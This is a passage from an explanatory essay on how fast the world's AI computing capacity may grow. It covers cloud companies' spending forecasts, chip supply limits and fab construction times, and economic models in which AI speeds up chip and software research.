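Much of the money comes from the five large cloud companies, which buy chips and rent them out. Their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses generate before investment) has been growing only 23% a year. If Epoch AI's fitted trends continue, their capital expenditure will overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already passed its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not until the second half of 2028. Once investment exceeds cash flow, a company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. The five could do this for years, especially since all are profitable, but further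 growth would then depend on lenders and shareholders.

Forecasters have often underestimated this spending. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extended the 70% trend to project $770 billion for the five companies in 2026, but noted that company statements and analysts pointed to slower growth. By October, TrendForce expected nine companies (the same five plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to spend $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The totals cover different companies, but TrendForce's 106% growth rate is well above the 70% trend.

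TrendForce expects growth of 60% in 2027. In July, the bank UBS expected 25% for that year and 6% for 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, cut its forecasts in November. It now expects buyers to spend $923 billion on AI chips in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026), which attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at AI companies, tighter financing and delays to American data centres. The new forecast for 2027 is $627 billion, according to 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026). On these forecasts, spending would grow only about 14% a year between 2027 and 2030, and better chips would provide most of the growth in compute.

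When prices are falling, a cut to forecast spending means a smaller cut to forecast compute. 456X Semi-AI attributes the spending cuts mainly to lower prices for memory and for Nvidia's chips, and the expected area of silicon falls much less. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of 2029 spending by 41%. If prices were also 30% lower than it had assumed, buyers would get only about 16% fewer chips. Demand didn't appear to have collapsed, either. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reported that companies renting out AI chips still had customers lined up for years.

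### Forecasts that include the supply chain

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), projects that the world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100), will grow about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Dean gets this figure by multiplying 1.35-fold growth in chip efficiency by 1.65-fold growth in chip production.

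| Millions of H100-equivalents | Dean's forecast | Sold, from Epoch AI's data | Running, from Epoch AI's data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | 18 | About 20 | 12–16 |
| End of 2026 | 40 | About 50 | 30–40 |
| End of 2027 | 100 | – | – |

The 2025 estimates use Epoch AI's figures and allow one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use. The 2026 estimates extend them by assuming that quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year. On these estimates, Dean's forecast looks roughly right, or slightly low. The comparison can't be much more precise, because most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

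*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's early 2026 review of its own forecasts, found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the largest training run possibly behind. Progress across all the quantitative predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace, so compute was closer to the forecast than most of the rest.

Dean was less accurate about what would limit production. He correctly identified packaging and HBM as the main limits in 2025, but thought wafers were very unlikely to become a main limit before 2028. By January 2026, TSMC was describing its wafers as the bottleneck. After 2027, Dean expects wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Chips would still improve 1.35-fold a year, so compute would grow 1.7-fold.

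Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a later scenario about Europe, builds on Dean's work and on Patel's count of EUV machines. It projects that growth in AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because EUV supply is limited. Total capacity would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. As a check, Europe 2031 calculates that half of the world's EUV capacity could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI chips over those years. The projected slowdown depends on assumed machine numbers, and ASML has since announced faster expansion than Patel assumed.

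Construction times could slow growth even if financing and machines are available. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors won't fund a thousandfold expansion at once because they can't be sure of the returns. They are more likely to fund a tenfold expansion, see what the new AI systems earn, and then decide on the next step. Each step takes longer than the last because it requires larger construction projects.

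| What the investment needs | Size of one company's investment | Time before it is ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

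Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the added delays push the date to about 2035.

This slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. The argument may still be right, because OpenAI has mostly been renting a larger share of chips and data centres that others had already decided to build. Once little of that capacity is left to rent, it will face the longer delays. Companies can shorten some of these delays. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal, but nobody has built a leading-edge fab nearly that fast.

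### Whether chips would keep improving

If spending levels off, compute still grows as price-performance improves, but chipmakers also pay for that improvement out of their sales. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the essayist Gwern shared Moore's 1995 worry that the cost of fabs would outgrow the industry's revenue and limit progress. Gwern thought a leading fab might cost more than $100 billion, adjusted for inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s, and suspected that companies would refuse to build such plants because they would be "bad business".

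Fab prices have risen more slowly than that. A 2 nm fab cost about $28 billion in 2025. If the price keeps doubling every five years, it will reach $100 billion around 2034, or about 2040 after adjusting for inflation. A $100 billion fab could still be profitable. Spread over 50,000 wafers a month for five years, its price comes to about $33,000 per wafer. With 40 working processors on each wafer, that is about $830 per processor, still a small part of the price of an AI chip. Ross made the same point in a 2003 article quoted by Gwern, writing that a $100 billion fab makes sense if its transistors are cheap enough to undercut those from a $10 billion fab.

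Gwern's argument depends on revenue, though, so it would become stronger again if the AI boom ended. A $100 billion fab that ran half empty would cost twice as much per wafer, and few products other than AI chips could cover the cost of even a full one. Progress probably wouldn't stop suddenly, since in Bloom and colleagues' model it slows only gradually when research effort stops growing. But that model leaves out the cost of fabs, and a company can abandon a new process because it doesn't expect enough customers, as GlobalFoundries did.

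### Models in which AI helps to build its successors

Forecasts that extend past trends don't account for the possibility that AI changes the cost of progress, but two economic models do. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model starts from "effective compute", the number of operations used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of human tasks, including research on chips and software, and this research increases effective compute further. More spending on AI speeds up the process by funding larger training runs and more research.

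The model depends on the returns to chip research. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research has produced about five doublings of operations per dollar. The GATE model bases its figure on this estimate, but where Davidson assumes paths for investment, GATE calculates the optimal amount, given the value of the work that AI could automate.

GATE also includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of growing quickly. In a common textbook version, this expense rises with the square of the growth rate. If expanding the stock of chips by 50% in a year adds an expense equal to 5% of the stock's initial value, then doubling it in a year adds 20%, and expanding it fivefold adds more than three times the initial value.

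Even with these costs, the investment in AI that GATE's results recommend is $25 trillion immediately, about 25 times the rate of spending in 2026. Epoch AI, which developed the model, calls this result dubious. Real investors are unsure whether AI will earn the money back, and GATE doesn't model in detail the steps that must happen in sequence, such as building a fab and then bringing it to full output. Investors facing an adjustment cost can expand faster by spending more, but no amount of money shortens a true delay. ASML's suppliers can't train an optics specialist in a month at any price, so a delay describes the chip industry better for the next few years.

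Both models base the returns to chip research on historical data. They lack comparable data on how much effective compute AI needs to automate a given share of human work, so they assume a relationship between the two. The $25 trillion result depends more on this assumption than on evidence from the chip industry.

### Moore's law with faster researchers

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used Moore's law to argue that returns to thinking could be very high. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he pointed out that chips improved exponentially while their designers' brains stayed the same. If the designers were AI systems running on those chips, each generation of chips would speed up work on the next.

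In the simplest case, every doubling of chip speed needs the same amount of thinking. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then run on the faster chips and think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Chip speed would become infinite after four years, so something must break the pattern before then.

Research effort on chips also rose a great deal, so each doubling took more thinking than the last. This weakens the argument less than one might expect. Economists write r for the number of times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The next doubling of output then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, and researchers who run on the chips do it twice as fast:

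time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

With an r of 5, each doubling needs 15% more research than the one before but takes only 57% as long, so the series ends after 4.7 years instead of four. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out acceleration. Chip research has become steadily harder, but its difficulty has grown much more slowly than chips have improved.

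The calculation assumes that research needs only thinking. Human designers also needed experiments, machines and fabs, so Moore's law doesn't show how fast chips would have improved if thinking alone had sped up.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a more detailed version, which separates three ways AI could increase the compute available to AI. In the software loop, AI writes better training methods and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of fabs makes better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more fabs, along with the mines and factories that supply them.

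The probabilities in the table come from the companion paper, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). Each is the chance that its loop, once fully automated, makes progress accelerate without help from the other two.

| Loop | Main delay | Growth in effective compute before physical limits | Chance of acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
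| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About a trillion-fold | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt fabs and make new chips | About a million-fold | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | About 100,000-fold on Earth | About 80% |

Forethought expects AI to automate software first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can record their own researchers doing it. Chip research would come next, because it is more varied, its experiments happen in the physical world, and much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to new ones. Chip production would come last because it also needs advanced robots.

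The ceilings are rough estimates. Chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current way of making chips. Reaching a million-fold would mean approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information in an ordinary computer. At 1.49-fold a year, a hundredfold gain is less than 12 years of progress, so the limits of present technology could matter well before Landauer's does. (Landauer's limit concerns energy and the 1.49 concerns price, so the comparison is loose.)

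For software, Davidson and colleagues start with measurements of how much more efficient programs have become. Estimates of r include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for a type of optimisation problem and 1.4 for image recognition. After allowing for improved abilities and for the computing power that AI experiments need, they consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range. The middle of this range is close to 1, so they put the chance of acceleration at about a half.

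For chip technology, they start with Davidson's r of about 5 and make four adjustments:

- They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, which lowers r to 3.
- Better chips can also train more capable AI researchers, as well as running more of them, and this raises it to about 6.
- They reduce it to about 4 because ideas get harder to find.
- They lower it again because experts think the current technology is nearing its limits, but don't give a final number.

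They conclude that r is probably still comfortably above 1. The starting figure comes from historical prices, but the adjustments are assumptions and judgements. One of the earlier estimates offers a partial check on the third adjustment, because the slower growth in transistors per die since 2016 implies an exponent of about 3 instead of 5. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.8, which is still above 1 but leaves a much smaller margin for the other problems.

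The chip production estimate rests on economic theory. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots' design raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The chip production probability is the highest of the three but has the least direct evidence, because no fully automated supply chain has ever existed.

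When several loops run together, Davidson and colleagues add the loops' r values. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined and about 90% for all three. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerated would be over 82%. Their 75% estimate is lower because they think the loops would tend to fail together, for example if extra intelligence didn't help research much.

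All these probabilities assume that AI has already replaced the people involved, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They don't cover when that replacement will happen, so an 80% chance that automated chip production would accelerate does not mean an 80% chance that it will accelerate by 2030.

### What cheaper thinking can't speed up

Multiplying r by 0.6 amounts to assuming that extra thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. Let T be the amount of thinking and X the amount of experimental work, both equal to 1 today. Two simple formulas give thinking a 60% weight but have very different consequences:

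flexible research = T^0.6 × X^0.4

bottlenecked research = 1 ÷ (0.6/T + 0.4/X)

| Thinking, with experiments unchanged | Flexible research | Bottlenecked research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times today's | 4.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 times today's | 16 times | 2.5 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.5 times |

In the bottlenecked case, AI gives chip research a large one-off boost, but further progress depends on running more experiments. Historical data can't show which formula is closer to the truth, because no chipmaker has ever had a hundred times the usual amount of thinking for each experiment. The real limit would also shift over time, since AI could choose better experiments or replace some with simulations, and revenue from the extra chips it helped to make could pay for more laboratories. The bottlenecked formula is therefore probably too pessimistic over decades, but it may describe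 the first few years well.

The delay of "many months" that Forethought gives for chip technology looks too short for new process nodes. A new node takes five to seven years, including three to five to build a fab and bring it to full output. During development, engineers wait about 12 weeks to see the full result of a change on a wafer. AI that could think instantly would shorten development, but most of the construction time would remain. Many months is a reasonable delay for a new chip design on an existing process, which needs no new fab. Such designs can still bring large gains, as Nvidia's did between the H100 and the GB300.

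A single scarce input can also limit chip production. If robots doubled the output of every factory in the supply chain except Zeiss's mirror workshops, ASML still couldn't make twice as many EUV machines. The argument for an r above 1 applies only once AI and robots can do essentially all the work, including the most specialised steps. Until then, the slowest step limits output, and the people who can do it become more valuable.

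AI already does some chip design. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit, which Google then included in an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve also made one important part of the software for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%. Neither result measures how much sooner a new generation of chips arrives, which we would need to know to estimate the chip technology loop.

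Forecasters have mostly assumed that AI will have little effect on hardware before 2028. To allow for AI-designed chips, Dean raised his estimate of the efficiency of the average AI chip made in 2027 by 9%, from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100. He chose this figure by judgement, expecting AI companies to use most of their automated researchers on software. The AI Futures Project leaves automated hardware research out of its newer model and notes that including it would shorten the predicted time to superintelligence.

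If AI loosens the limits on compute before 2030, it will probably do so mainly through better chip designs, higher yields and faster use of existing machines. A manufacturing process that AI researchers began developing in 2027 would still need fabs, which would be unlikely to reach full output before the early 2030s.
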